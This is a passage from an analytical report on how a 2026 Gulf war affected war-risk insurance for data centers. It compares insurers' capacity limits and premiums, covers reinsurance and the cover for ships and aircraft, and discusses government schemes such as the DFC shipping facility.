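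"Affected" also covers very different amounts of damage, from a near miss to the UAE zone whose data Amazon later said it could not restore. Ma's figure of three counts buildings, whereas an insurer pays for each insured loss. When Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, a second hit on the same building would not have changed Ma's figure, but it could have led to another claim.

The count is more useful for judging the old price. If insurers had covered all 233 data centers at 0.25%, the premiums would have covered about 0.6 full-limit losses a year, or one every 21 months, before expenses. If all three Amazon buildings had been insured on those terms and had suffered full-limit losses, the attack of 1 March would have used up about five years of premiums from the whole region. The pre-war rate was clearly too low for a Gulf at war, but we can't tell from the count whether the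 right rate was 2% or 11%.

### Why capacity matters more than price for a large campus

Suppose a developer owns a $4 billion campus and wants as much war cover as insurers will sell. The table applies Peiser's rates to policies of every size, though the rate on a very large policy may differ.

| Situation | Largest policy | Yearly premium | Uninsured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | $3 billion | $7.5 million | $1 billion |
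| If only the price had changed | $3 billion | $150 million | $1 billion |
| If only capacity had changed | $100 million | $0.25 million | $3.9 billion |
| April 2026 | $100 million | $5 million | $3.9 billion |

The developer's premium falls from $7.5 million to $5 million because the largest policy it can buy now covers only 2.5% of the campus, down from 75%.

If insurers had raised the price but still offered the old protection, the developer could have kept it for $150 million a year, nearly 4% of the campus's value. That might make the project unprofitable, but the developer could try to share the cost with tenants, or a government could subsidise it. Neither option works if no insurer sells the cover. A bank that insists on full insurance then has to drop the condition, find a guarantor or refuse the loan, and lower premiums would not change that.

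For a small data center, the price matters more than the limit. A $100 million limit would fully cover a building worth $80 million, but insuring its full value now costs $4 million a year instead of $200,000. The limit becomes the bigger problem for sites worth more than about $100 million on Peiser's figures, or $200 million on Marsh's. Even Marsh's higher limit would cover only 5% of the $4 billion campus.

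On a campus of ten buildings worth $400 million each, a $100 million war policy would cover only a quarter of one building. The developer might sensibly insure against losing one or two buildings rather than the full $4 billion, assuming no single attack would flatten the whole campus. *Over-insured data centers are a growing problem, Willis says* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a related complaint about data center insurance in general from the broker Willis, part of WTW, that demand for capacity was outrunning any measurement of the actual risk at many sites. But after Iran's repeated attacks on Bahrain in July, planning for just one hit would be optimistic.

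A company with several small data centers in different cities was better placed to get cover than the owner of one campus, provided it insured each site separately. Howden Re reported much greater success in placing cover for single locations and small limits than for large programmes covering many sites.

### The worldwide shortage of ordinary cover

Very large data centers are hard to insure in peaceful countries too. Rosanes (2026) reported in November that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured (*Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*). A day later, San Jose (2026) described the same difficulty in the United States, where construction in storm-prone states makes it worse (*Data center scale is maxing out US insurance limits*). Developers had been complaining for some time, and McDonnell (2026) listed sceptical insurers alongside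 hardware shortages, angry neighbours and slow permits (*Data centers have an insurance problem*).

These reports describe a shortage of ordinary insurance rather than war cover, so a half-uninsured campus in Texas is not evidence of what war did to the Gulf. Ordinary capacity has been growing, but the campuses have grown faster. Two weeks after Peiser described the $100 million maximum for war cover, Aon raised the capacity of its data center insurance programme to $3.5 billion, and in July it raised it again, to $5 billion (Aon, 2026). The $4 billion campus would fit inside that programme on size alone, but a $10 billion campus would be half uninsured even if it used all of it. Construction contracts for data centers now reach into the tens of billions of dollars, according to *Global Specialties 2026 Market Update* (2026) from Marsh Re, Marsh's reinsurance arm.

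Delpuech (2026), in *Boom in Hyperscale Data Centers Puts Re/Insurers to the Test*, calls the campuses the latest growth opportunity for the insurance industry. Ordinary property insurance became cheaper throughout the first half of the year. Rates fell 12% worldwide in the second quarter, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026). In Marsh's region of India, the Middle East and Africa, they fell 10% in the first quarter and 19% in the second. A data center owner in Dubai might therefore have paid less for fire insurance in April than a year earlier, even though a new war policy that month cost twenty times its old price.

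War cover, by contrast, became scarce because insurers worried about accumulation and sharply cut how much they would sell on each building, even though the buildings' value had barely changed. New money can gradually relieve the worldwide shortage, and falling rates suggest that plenty is available. But the amount of war cover in the Gulf depends mostly on whether insurers expect more strikes.

Aon's programme includes up to $1 billion of terrorism capacity, according to Baxtel, a data center information company. That doesn't solve the problem in Abu Dhabi, because terrorism policies often exclude attacks by a state's armed forces, and $1 billion is the maximum for a programme that Aon sells in much safer places.

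### Prices and capacity after April

Prices seem to have stopped climbing during the spring. Marsh's second-quarter index reported that political violence rates had "stabilised as new markets added capacity". A stable rate can still be high, for example at 5%. Marsh's finding also covers a region from India to South Africa, and a data center in Bahrain may have fared worse than the average.

On 17 June the United States and Iran signed their interim deal, which provided for a 60-day ceasefire. The ceasefire broke down within days, according to Nair. He still expected war premiums to ease gradually and clients who had put off buying to return once tensions fell. As a broker in Dubai he had an interest in optimism, but Critchley had made a similar forecast in March. Critchley expected insurers to become willing to offer cover again fairly quickly if the fighting eased, with prices falling but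 staying above pre-war levels. Contingent cover, for losses that begin at a supplier, would take longer to return, he said.

Lockton's *PV Insurance Market Update* (2026), written after the move towards peace in June, described the market as "stabilising, not resetting". It predicted that prices would probably ease for owners who had bought at the height of the conflict but might still rise for those with pre-war policies. Suppose one owner bought a $100 million policy in January for $250,000, another bought the same policy in April for $5 million, and the market rate has fallen to 3% by the time they renew. Both would then pay $3 million, which is $2 million less than the second owner paid before but twelve times what the first owner paid.

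Lockton expected owners of offices and residential buildings to benefit first, because insurers were more cautious about oil and gas, ports, airports and power. It did not say which group data centers belonged to. Insurers were probably cautious about those with American owners or tenants, because data centers had been named as military targets.

Howden Re's account of the 1 July renewals was gloomier than Marsh's index. It described upward pressure on rates, less cover from each reinsurer, and underwriting decisions based on a target list that could change within 24 hours. Both accounts may be right, because Marsh was summarising a quarter's renewals across many countries, while Howden Re was describing reinsurance and made its harshest remarks about the most exposed risks. Both firms noticed new insurers entering the market, as one would expect when the premium on a policy rises from $250,000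 to $5 million.

Missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites later that month. At the start of September, Marsh Re reported that prices had tightened where losses were concentrated, while elsewhere the earlier decline had paused. Many owners in the Middle East who had never bought cover for war on land were now asking for it. In June, Marsh Re had arranged a new consortium, a group of insurers selling cover together, which could offer up to $47.5 million on one property in the Middle East and up to $345 million globally. Even if the $47.5 million came on top of Marsh's earlier $200 million, the total would cover about 6% of a $4 billion campus. Marsh Re's key findings don't include a rate to compare with Peiser's 5%.

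Robert Hull of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said cover was still available in the Gulf at that point, though some firms wanted almost no exposure there while others were seeking out the high-priced business, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Data centres* (2026). He was talking mainly about cover for ships, which insurers can reprice much faster than cover for buildings.

The war then spread, which made spring prices a weaker guide to later ones. *Saudis and Houthis Exchange Strikes, Yemenis Flee by Boat* (Abdallah, Ehab and Maher, 2026) reported strikes in both directions across the Saudi-Yemeni border in mid-September. By 7 October drones and missiles had hit Saudi international airports and killed several people, according to *Multiple fatalities reported as drones, missiles hit Saudi international airports* (Sellers, 2026). Critchley had warned in March that if the conflict expanded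 geographically, some insurers could order their underwriters to stop taking new business, and the effects could reach markets outside the region. His warning makes a second drop in insurance capacity plausible, especially in Saudi Arabia, but it doesn't show what insurers charged in the autumn. A data center owner renewing in December could have faced a rate well above or below 5%.

Many reinsurance contracts renew on 1 January, and their terms affect how much war cover insurers can sell in 2027. The last one-year policies sold before the war expire by the end of February. Owners who have been paying 0.25% throughout the conflict will then have to pay the new rate, which may have fallen since April.

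## Insurers' losses and their limits on exposure

How much war cover insurers will sell in 2027 depends partly on their losses in 2026, and estimates of those losses are still rough. Howden Re's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), dated 28 May, quotes the best-known estimate, from the trade publication Insurance Insider, of $2 billion to $3 billion for political violence insurers worldwide. Insurance Insider expected the war to be the costliest event ever for this class of insurance. That ranking is open to dispute, because a chart in the same report seems to put the Chilean riots of 2019 higher, at $3.5 billion against $3 billion for the war. The ranking and the chart could both be right if ordinary property insurers, which often cover riots, paid much of the Chilean losses.

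On 2 April Joe Peiser of Aon told Hoffman that four years of war in Ukraine had cost insurers an estimated $750 million, and that Middle East losses would exceed that even if the fighting stopped immediately. Howden Re's chart seems to put the Ukraine losses at $1.5 billion, so the estimates differ by a factor of two even after four years of claims. Peiser also said insurers had been "orders of magnitude" less active in Ukraine. The Gulf war probably cost them more because they had sold far more cover in the Gulf, regardless of which war destroyed more property.

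Loss estimates stayed in the same range over the summer. Around 1 July, Howden said losses were approaching double the class's yearly premium of about $1.5 billion (Wells, 2026, *PV&T reinsurance market contended with ‘unusually dynamic’ environment at July 1*). In early September, Marsh Re put losses above $2 billion and the premium at about $2.5 billion, and expected the first loss-making year since the attacks of 11 September 2001. On Marsh Re's figures, war losses equaled about 80% of the year's premiums, which is enough for an overall loss because commissions, salaries and claims from all other countries come out of the same premiums.

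Lloyd's of London estimated on 3 September that its losses from the war were £1.4 billion ($1.9 billion) after reinsurance (Sellers, 2026, *Lloyd's puts a $1.9bn number on the Iran war*). Sellers describes this as the cost of six months of fighting, but half-year accounts normally stop at 30 June, so the figure may not cover the July missiles. It also includes losses on ships. Jim Bichard, the Lloyd's finance chief, called it "a very initial estimate", based mostly on damage that insurers assume has happened but that no policyholder has yet reported (Garlick, 2026, *Lloyd's £1.4bn Iran war loss estimate is largely based on exposures*). Detailed information from the region was still scarce, and Gulf governments may have contributed to that. A risk analyst told Dyson (2026) in March that they might under-report damage to protect their reputation for safety.

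Results from Pelagos, a Bermuda insurer, are the clearest sign of what the later fighting cost. Its Middle East losses doubled in the third quarter, according to Hines (2026) in *Pelagos posts 91.5% combined ratio as Middle East losses double in Q3*, and came to $116 million together with losses around the Black Sea. Some of the increase may come from late claims for spring damage, and some from claims for ships, so one company's results don't show whether the whole market's loss has passed $3 billion.

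Nobody has published the data centers' share of the total. It is probably small, because Howden Re's log of attacks lists the three Amazon buildings among refineries, ports, hotels and gas plants. The other claims still affect data center owners, because the same insurers and reinsurers cover all of these properties.

### How one war uses up an insurer's limits

Suppose an insurer has sold 30 war policies, ten each in Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Bahrain, and each has a limit of $50 million. Its accumulation in the Gulf is $1.5 billion. It assumes that a war would destroy at most 10% of that, and it is willing to lose $100 million of its own money. Its reinsurers have agreed to pay the next $200 million. The most cover it can sell is

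$$\frac{\$100\text{ million} + \$200\text{ million}}{10\%} = \$3\text{ billion}.$$

It has room for another $1.5 billion, and would readily sell a $50 million policy to a new data center.

Then drones destroy six of the 30 buildings. The insurer pays $100 million and its reinsurers pay $200 million, which uses up both sums. The other 24 policies, with limits of $1.2 billion, are still in force. The insurer also now assumes that a war could destroy 20% of its limits, because one just did. Even if it puts up another $100 million of its own, its room for new policies shrinks or disappears:

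| Situation | Reinsurance | Share a war could destroy | Most it can sell | Already sold | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | $200 million | 10% | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| After, with reinsurance fully replaced | $200 million | 20% | $1.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| After, with reinsurance half replaced | $100 million | 20% | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | None |

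In the last row, the insurer turns away the new data center even if no drone has reached that part of Abu Dhabi, because the next attack could add its claim to those from the 24 buildings already covered. With room for another $300 million of exposure, the insurer could use it all on one campus. But six $50 million policies in different places earn the same premium at the same rate, and one drone is unlikely to hit all six. The insurer therefore has a reason to offer each site a small limit even when it has room for more.

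In the spring of 2026 the market probably looked more like the middle row than the last. About a quarter of the relevant reinsurance programmes in London and worldwide renewed on 1 April, and Howden Re reported that their terms were largely unchanged. On 2 April Peiser described the collapse in cover for a single data center. Insurers therefore probably made the first cuts because of their own view of how much a war could destroy. Wells reported that by 1 July reinsurers were pulling back too, taking smaller shares of each risk and paying only after larger losses.

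A local insurer that has had no claims may still have to cut its limits because of its reinsurer's losses elsewhere. Many Gulf owners buy from local insurers, which then reinsure the risk in London, as the law firm Kennedys (2026) explained at the start of the war. Insurers in Bahrain and Dubai may have no customers in common but still rely on the same London reinsurer. If buildings covered by the Bahraini insurer burn, that reinsurer may offer less cover to the Dubai insurer as well.

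Some insurers also use one reinsurance programme for ships, energy sites and buildings. Marsh Re warns that war losses can use up the shared limit and leave the insurer exposed on everything else. Marsh Re earns money from arranging separate programmes, but its point is sound, because a claim for a damaged tanker could leave less reinsurance for a data center.

Bolivar (2026) writes in *Howden Re analysis points to aggregation risk from multi-country strikes* that strikes in several countries might also count as one event, which could exhaust reinsurance faster. Suppose the insurer above loses $300 million in the UAE and $300 million in Bahrain, and its contract pays up to $200 million per event after the first $100 million. The reinsurers owe $400 million if the strikes count as two events. If they count as one, the reinsurers owe $200 million and the insurer bears the other $400 million.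 An insurer often can't know how a court or arbitrator will rule, so it has good reason to plan for the worse outcome.

### The $50 billion of policies sold before the war

Insurers had badly underpriced the risk. Peiser estimates that they sold $50 billion in war policies at pre-war prices. If every owner paid 0.25%, those policies earned about $125 million a year, so a loss of $2 billion to $3 billion equals 16 to 24 years of that income.

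The same loss is 4% to 6% of $50 billion. If most of it fell on these policies, insurers would have needed to charge everyone roughly the 5% they were charging in April to cover a year like 2026, before expenses. The match is partly luck, since both the loss and the $50 billion are loose estimates, but it makes the April price look less like panic or profiteering.

The old policies also left less cover for new buyers. Their prices were fixed, and each policy counted against its insurer's exposure limit until it expired, as the 24 surviving policies did in the example. If the expiry dates were evenly spread up to the end of February 2027, about $4.5 billion of cover would have expired each month after Peiser spoke, and half the total would have expired by mid-September. If many of the policies began on 1 January, a common renewal date, much of the cover would have stayed in force until the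 end of the year.

For owners, the expiry date was largely a matter of luck. Suppose two neighbouring data centers each had a $1 billion war policy costing $2.5 million a year. The first policy ended in March, and on Aon's April terms its owner could buy only $100 million of new cover, for $5 million. The second policy ran until December, so its owner still had $1 billion of cover when missiles hit Bahrain in July. A bank that had lent the same amount against each building would have been far better protected on the second loan, although both buildings faced the same danger.

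When a policy expires, its insurer can charge more and also take less risk. When the second owner's policy shrinks from $1 billion to $100 million, its insurers' exposure in the Gulf falls by $900 million. They could sell that cover to someone else in the region or keep their exposure lower.

### Why insurers could absorb the loss

Lloyd's said in its second-quarter market message that it did "not see the need to request a Major Loss return", a special report it can demand from its insurers after a very costly event. In *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*, the law firm Browne Jacobson interpreted this to mean that the war mattered to specialist insurers but was not a shock to the whole system.

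The accounts mostly support that reading. The £1.4 billion loss is about 3% of the £48.4 billion of capital at Lloyd's, and Lloyd's chief executive, Patrick Tiernan, did not expect a "capital event". He also expected no material effect on profit. That is harder to accept, because the loss equals 40% of the market's £3.5 billion pre-tax profit for the half-year. That profit was 16.8% lower than a year earlier, although insurance prices were also falling.

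The loss was smaller still for reinsurers as a group. Marsh Re's *2027 Renewal Outlook* (2026) projects their capital at $705 billion this year, up 6%, and $3 billion is 0.4% of that. Munich Re, one of the largest, reported about €90 million of war claims for the first quarter. In October it raised its profit forecast for the year to €6.6 billion after a quiet period for natural disasters (Rosanes, 2026, *Low catastrophe losses drive Munich Re guidance raise ahead of soft renewal*).

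Insurers could clearly afford to cover more Gulf buildings, but they were reluctant to risk losing a large sum in one place. A profitable year elsewhere does little to reduce that reluctance.

### Whether new capacity reached data centers

The Fidelis Partnership, an underwriting firm, leads the consortium that Marsh Re arranged in June. The consortium's money comes mainly from Pelagos, with more from Lloyd's insurers, according to Global Reinsurance's *The TFP-led consortium will deploy up to $47.5m per risk* (2026). The consortium covers at most $47.5 million for one property in the Middle East, about a seventh of its global limit, although Fidelis presented the launch as a decision to "lean in, not step back". Fully covering a $1 billion data center in the region would take 22 consortiums with the same limit. Fidelis also has a consortium for AI data centers under construction, so the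 low limit probably reflects the region more than the type of building.

Marsh Re also arranged three "quota shares" for the Middle East, contracts in which reinsurers take a fixed percentage of the premium and claims on every policy. If they take 75%, an insurer willing to lose $10 million on a site can sell a $40 million limit. Howden Re reported that the insurer Hiscox set up a separate vehicle, known as a sidecar, to sell cover in the region off its balance sheet. Two smaller insurers, Lancashire and Mosaic, expanded their war business.

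None of these announcements names a Gulf data center as a customer. Around 1 July, many reinsurers were avoiding Western interests and also declining airports, oil refineries, desalination plants and ports. Howden did not list data centers among those sectors, so a small, locally owned one with local customers might have found cover. A building full of Amazon's or Microsoft's servers would probably have counted as a Western interest, so the new money most likely went to the sites that needed it least.

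Data centers also have their own accumulation problem. According to Marsh Re, one large loss can lead to claims on several kinds of policy and against several insurers that cover the same operator or campus. An insurer might refuse to cover a building in Abu Dhabi because it already has too much exposure in the Gulf or covers too many data centers for the same cloud company.

Reports in the autumn of plentiful war cover were about ships and aircraft. Intelligent Insurer's *Capacity abundant* (2026), published on 20 September, described a surplus of reinsurance for ships that dated from before the war. In November, airlines were hoping for cuts of 10% to 15% in the price of their war cover, according to Insurance Insider's *Q4 airline renewals*. Unlike data centers, ships and aircraft can leave a war zone, so these reports are poor evidence about war cover for data centers.

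### Signs from the January 2027 renewals

Most reinsurance looked set to get cheaper on 1 January. Rosanes linked Munich Re's good year to further price falls, and Marsh Re described abundant capital competing for a shrinking pool of premiums. *Specialty reinsurance bucks wider softening trend as losses drive divergence* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026) reports the broker Willis Re's view that specialist classes were an exception because their losses were holding prices up. Marsh Re expected the marine and energy market to split according to each buyer's loss record. If war cover follows the same pattern, an insurer with heavy Gulf claims could pay more in January while one without them pays less.

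Howden warned in July that continued escalation would increasingly strain the reinsurance limits available for the region. The companies that reinsure the reinsurers might then become more cautious too. The fighting since July makes that more likely.

On 25 November Sven Althoff, a board member at the reinsurer Hannover Re, said the January renewals were running later than usual and that talks were largely about price (Evans, 2026, *Reinsurance renewals running later than usual, focus remains largely on price*). He was describing reinsurance in general, but a delay is awkward for a data center owner whose war policy ends on 31 December. An insurer that doesn't yet know how much reinsurance it will have in January may quote late, or offer only the limit it could afford to pay alone.

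## Ships, aircraft and US government reinsurance

A data center owner who bought a year's war cover in January 2026 kept the January price until the policy expired, but shipowners lost their earlier price within days. In March all 12 members of the International Group of P&I Clubs gave 72 hours' notice that they were cancelling parts of their war cover in the Gulf, S&P Global reported. Most planned to offer the cover again on new terms. The clubs are mutual insurers that cover the liabilities of 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Insurers kept selling war cover for ships and aircraft during the months when they would sell only about $100 million of it on a data center.

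### A new price for each voyage

According to Kennedys' *War with Iran implications for the insurance market*, hull insurers had already excluded much of the Persian Gulf and the Red Sea from their ordinary policies before the war, so shipowners had to agree terms before calling there. Where a war policy included the Gulf, many insurers cancelled it and sold the cover back at a higher premium, as Kennedys' *Iran War triggers a reshaped marine insurance risk landscape* describes. In both cases, the owner has to negotiate cover for a single ship and voyage.

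Before the war, war risk insurance for one crossing of the Strait of Hormuz cost about 0.25% of the ship's value, according to *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026), or half that, according to *Strait of Hormuz crisis* (Sellers, 2026). At 0.25%, insuring one crossing cost as much as a year's war cover on a building of the same value.

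By March, war-risk cover for a crossing cost 2% to 3%, according to Howden Re, and Marsh put the peak at 10%. Brokers saw the price fall below 2% before the June ceasefire failed. On 9 July Marsh put it at 2% to 6%, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back* (2026). *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026) cites four industry sources who gave a range of 6% to 9% in late September. Recamara reported 3% to 8% in late June, which is hard to square with the brokers' figure of below 2% at around that time. No-claim discounts, which gCaptain says are often large, may explain part of the gap.

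An insurer that can change its price every week risks much less if it gets the price wrong. Its exposure also ends when the ship leaves the Gulf, whereas insurers of buildings had to wait for their underpriced pre-war policies to expire. Short contracts can help the customer too. A building owner who bought a year's cover at 5% in April was still paying for it in June, when cover for some tanker crossings was below 2%.

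The September prices look high relative to the number of attacks. UK Maritime Trade Operations, the British office that tracks incidents at sea, reported about 18 attacks in the strait and the Persian Gulf that month, based on figures in *Iran Ramps Up Ship Attacks in Hormuz as Oil, Gas Flows Rise* (Longley, Liao and Smith, 2026). If only 50 ships a day crossed, compared with an average of 178 before the war, there would have been one attack for every 83 crossings, or 1.2%, and many attacks damage a ship without sinking it. Tankers are more likely to be attacked than the average ship, and discounts lower what owners pay, but insurers were probably still charging well above the expected loss.

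Shipowners who find war insurance too expensive can delay a voyage. In late March, according to Sellers, the war premium for one loaded tanker's voyage was $7.5 million, more than the $6.5 million the ship earned for delivering the oil. Several hundred ships stayed at anchor. A data center's owner can't avoid the risk by suspending operations, because a drone can still hit the building when the servers are off.

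Shipowners can also avoid the ports that make them a target. In September the Houthis said they would attack only ships linked to Saudi Arabia. Saul found that cover for a tanker calling at Yanbu, the main Saudi port on the Red Sea, rose to about 3% of the ship's value, while owners of tankers with no Saudi connection typically paid 0.2% to 0.3%. An owner could save about nine-tenths of the premium by loading elsewhere, and the shipping company Heidmar was avoiding Saudi ports. Amazon cannot do the same with a building in Bahrain, because Iran objects to the company itself.

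Ships cannot always leave, though. Many were stuck in the Gulf in the spring. Kennedys warned that an owner deprived of a ship for 12 months could claim for a "constructive total loss", in which the insurer treats the ship as lost even though it is still afloat. Owners made such claims after Russia's invasion of Ukraine trapped ships in the Black Sea.

### How aircraft kept their cover

Aircraft insurers mostly negotiated extra premiums instead of issuing formal notices to exclude the region. Rosanes (2026), in *How aviation war risk cover survived the Middle East conflict intact*, credits their experience with the war in Ukraine. That war had trapped leased aircraft in Russia and forced insurers to raise war rates from historic lows, according to the broker WTW in Insurance Business' *Iran conflict reshapes airline insurance pricing into 2026*. WTW still described capacity as plentiful.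 Aircraft insurers had therefore already repriced once when the Gulf war began, while competition had just been pushing down political violence rates for buildings.

Price Forbes (2026), another broker, said on 25 March that insurers had generally resisted sending cancellation notices to airlines in the region. The insurers had not agreed on a common approach and were still debating how much an airline's operations had to change before an insurer could reopen the policy's terms.

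Airlines' war risk cover got worse. Operators had to seek advance approval for flights into countries including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Aviation News Online's *Aviation insurers tighten war risk terms as Middle East war strains market*, which also mentions some cancellation notices. Kennedys' *Impacts of war in Iran on the insurance sector* reports premium increases of 10% or more for lower-risk airlines and much larger ones on Middle Eastern routes. The twentyfold rise for buildings should be compared with the increase for Gulf-based airlines rather than with that 10%, but Kennedys gives no figure for Gulf-based airlines.

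Some airlines also moved part of their fleets to Geneva, London and Teruel in Spain. White & Case's *Facing headwinds* says this helped because insurers feared that one attack on a Gulf hub would produce many claims. If an airline keeps 50 aircraft worth $150 million each at one airport, $7.5 billion is within reach of the same missiles. Flying 30 of the aircraft to Spain cuts that to $3 billion in a day or two. The owner of a ten-building data center campus can copy data to Europe, but the buildings and most of the chips stay where they are.

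Airlines were no better insured against lost income than cloud customers were. Airlines' policies for disrupted operations typically exclude war, an industry source said in Insurance Journal's *Insurance Gaps Leave Airlines Exposed as Iran Conflict Widens* (2026), so an airline that cancelled its Dubai flights usually bore the loss.

### The $40 billion scheme for ships

On 3 March President Trump ordered the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that finances and insures private investment abroad, to cover Gulf shipping "at a very reasonable price". Three days later DFC pledged $20 billion of reinsurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DFC Shipping Reinsurance Facility* (2026). DFC then chose the American insurer Chubb to lead the scheme. On 3 April six more American companies, including AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Travelers, Liberty Mutual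 and Starr, joined and raised the total to $40 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *From Debt Swaps to War Zones*.

Chubb sets the prices, issues the policies and handles the claims (Chubb, 2026). Its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said the private insurers and the government each bear half the risk (Royal Gazette, *Greenberg*, 2026). If that split applies to every claim, the loss of a $100 million tanker would cost each side $50 million. DFC can pay from its reserves or borrow from the Treasury. Its reserves for insurance claims were $6.4 billion in the 2025 financial year, less than a third of what it had pledged.

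A ship qualified for the insurance only if it traveled in a US naval convoy, and it could join a convoy only if its owner bought the insurance. *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled* (Schuler, 2026) quotes Greenberg as saying on 22 April that the convoys had "yet to occur". Other conditions were less clear, and Senator Jeanne Shaheen asked DFC how it would select ships, set premiums and avoid helping Russia, Iran or China.

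According to Sellers in *Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix*, nobody had used the scheme two months after its launch. The navy had guided only two ships through the strait, in early May. By September the United States was "providing some cover" in Hormuz, Heidmar's chief executive told Saul, apparently meaning military protection. The scheme may therefore have been used after the spring.

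The US scheme offered insurance to owners who could mostly get it already. In a survey of insurers in the Lloyd's marine war market, 88% were still willing to cover hulls and over 90% offered cargo cover. The insurers' trade association published those figures to rebut reports that insurance was keeping ships away, but shipping executives agreed that it wasn't. "Ships do not move without crews", René Kofod-Olsen of the ship manager V.Group told Insurance Journal (2026), and crews wanted a guarantee of safety.

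In June Chubb also began leading a private consortium at Lloyd's, separate from the government's scheme. It offers up to $200 million each for hull, liability and cargo risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb Leads New Lloyd's War Risk Consortium for Hormuz Shipping* (2026). The consortium that Marsh Re arranged for buildings in the same month would insure a single property in the Middle East for at most $47.5 million.

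Longley and colleagues reported that oil shipments through Hormuz were close to their prewar level by early October, even though Iran was attacking tankers more often. Two weeks earlier, cover had cost 6% to 9% of a ship's value. Very expensive insurance evidently did not stop the trade, which supports the view that a data center developer should worry more about the missing insurance capacity than about the 5% rate.

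Critics also called the scheme too small. J.P. Morgan's analysts estimated that 329 vessels in the Gulf might need up to $352 billion of cover, or a little over $1 billion each, so $40 billion would cover only about 37 ships. But DFC planned to provide the cover on a rolling basis, so the same money could protect another 37 ships once the first convoy was through. Ten data center campuses worth $4 billion each would also use the full $40 billion, but their policies would tie up the money for a full year.

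### Whether governments could insure data centers

The DFC scheme covers ships and their cargo, not data centers. The developer of a data center in Abu Dhabi could ask DFC for a separate policy, but Congress has capped the agency's support for high-income countries, including all six Gulf monarchies, at $20.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the shipping scheme could use up to 97.6% of that, leaving about $500 million for everything else. DFC must also give priority to poorer countries, and its approval process can take more than a year.

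The World Bank's guarantee agency, MIGA, sells similar insurance. So do export credit agencies, which governments use to support their own exporters and which would have an interest in insuring a data center full of their country's equipment. Public insurers don't always announce such policies, and DFC did not disclose most of its deals in Ukraine, so a Gulf data center could have public insurance without outsiders knowing. Gulf governments can also bear the risk by paying for projects themselves.

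DFC's work in Ukraine is an example of public war cover for buildings. Most private insurers stopped covering the country after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, which left DFC and MIGA as insurers of last resort. According to the Center for Global Development, DFC insured a gas pipeline, farming and manufacturing businesses, healthcare and higher education against war damage. DFC also backed a domestic reinsurance programme, in which local insurers sell the policies and pass on part of the risk.

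DFC's policies generally run for 3 to 20 years and can cover an investor's whole loss, up to $1 billion. In April, DFC removed mention of that ceiling from its application portal. A bank making a 15-year loan would find a DFC policy far more useful than a one-year private one, even at the same price.

The Ukrainian programme was tiny by the standards of AI campuses. The Congressional Research Service puts DFC's worldwide political risk insurance at about $1 billion at the end of 2025, and its active reinsurance projects at $75 million. That reinsurance total is less than the $100 million policy that a single Gulf data center could still buy in April.

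Sharing the risk equally, as DFC and Chubb do, wouldn't provide enough cover for a large campus either. If private insurers will bear only $100 million on one site, a government that matches them raises the limit to $200 million, or 5% of a $4 billion campus. To insure the campus fully, the government would have to bear $3.9 billion.

There is still a good argument for US government cover for Gulf data centers. Private insurers could afford to lose $4 billion but don't want to lose it in one place, whereas the US government could easily absorb such a loss. The Center for Global Development, which opposes the shipping scheme, supports DFC's role as an insurer of last resort where private companies have pulled out. Large Gulf data centers fit that description much better than tankers do. A government might also value the computing power, or the use of its own country's chips, more than the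 rent a private investor receives.

However, cheap public cover would subsidize developers to build within range of Iranian missiles. If 5% a year is the right price for the missing $3.9 billion of cover, a government that charged 1% would collect $39 million instead of $195 million, a hidden subsidy of $156 million a year. The developer would then have less reason to spread the buildings out or choose a safer country. Limiting public cover to existing data centers would weaken this objection, since their owners have already chosen their sites, but developers might expect the same treatment for the next campus.

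DFC has also relied on recovering what it pays in claims. Between 1971 and 2024, the agency and its predecessor paid about $1.06 billion and recovered $1.02 billion, usually by pursuing the host government. That works when a government has seized a factory but still wants American investment. The Center for Global Development argues that recovery from Iran would be impossible, which is probably true while the two countries are at war. One $1 billion claim for a burned data center could therefore cost DFC about 25 times the total net losses from those 53 years.

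A Gulf government would be a more natural insurer than the United States in one respect, because it controls the air defences and would benefit from protecting what it insured. But it would have to pay claims while the war was cutting its oil exports. The United States could bear the loss more easily, but its taxpayers have less reason to insure a campus in Abu Dhabi unless most of the tenants are American.

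## Pure Data Centre Group's pause and the split among investors

Private insurers sold little war cover for large data centers and no government was offering to replace it, so a private developer in the Gulf could carry the risk itself or stop spending. Shrapnel had damaged a data center on Yas Island in Abu Dhabi belonging to Pure Data Centres Group (Pure DC), a London developer owned by the American investment firm Oaktree. In late April 2026 Pure DC's chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, told CNBC that the company had temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*.

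Yet at about the same time, on 27 April, Pure DC (2026) said it had "recommitted its focus on the Middle East". The Abu Dhabi utility TAQA had approved raising the Yas Island site's capacity from 41 to 48 megawatts, and Pure had formed a joint venture to develop a data center in Riyadh, initially designed for 57.6 megawatts. Wojtaszek told CNBC that he still saw the region as a "long-term opportunity", according to Ars Technica's *Drone strikes on data centers spook Big Tech, halting Middle East projects* (2026).

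The two statements are compatible. One 20-megawatt building already operates on Yas Island, and most of the remaining capacity depends on a second building that the company has yet to add, according to Pure DC's *Abu Dhabi Yas Island (AUH01)*. Pure has already paid for the first building and gains nothing by closing it, but the second needs new money. TAQA's approval allows Pure to spend that money but doesn't oblige it to, and having a design for Riyadh doesn't oblige Pure to spend money there either.

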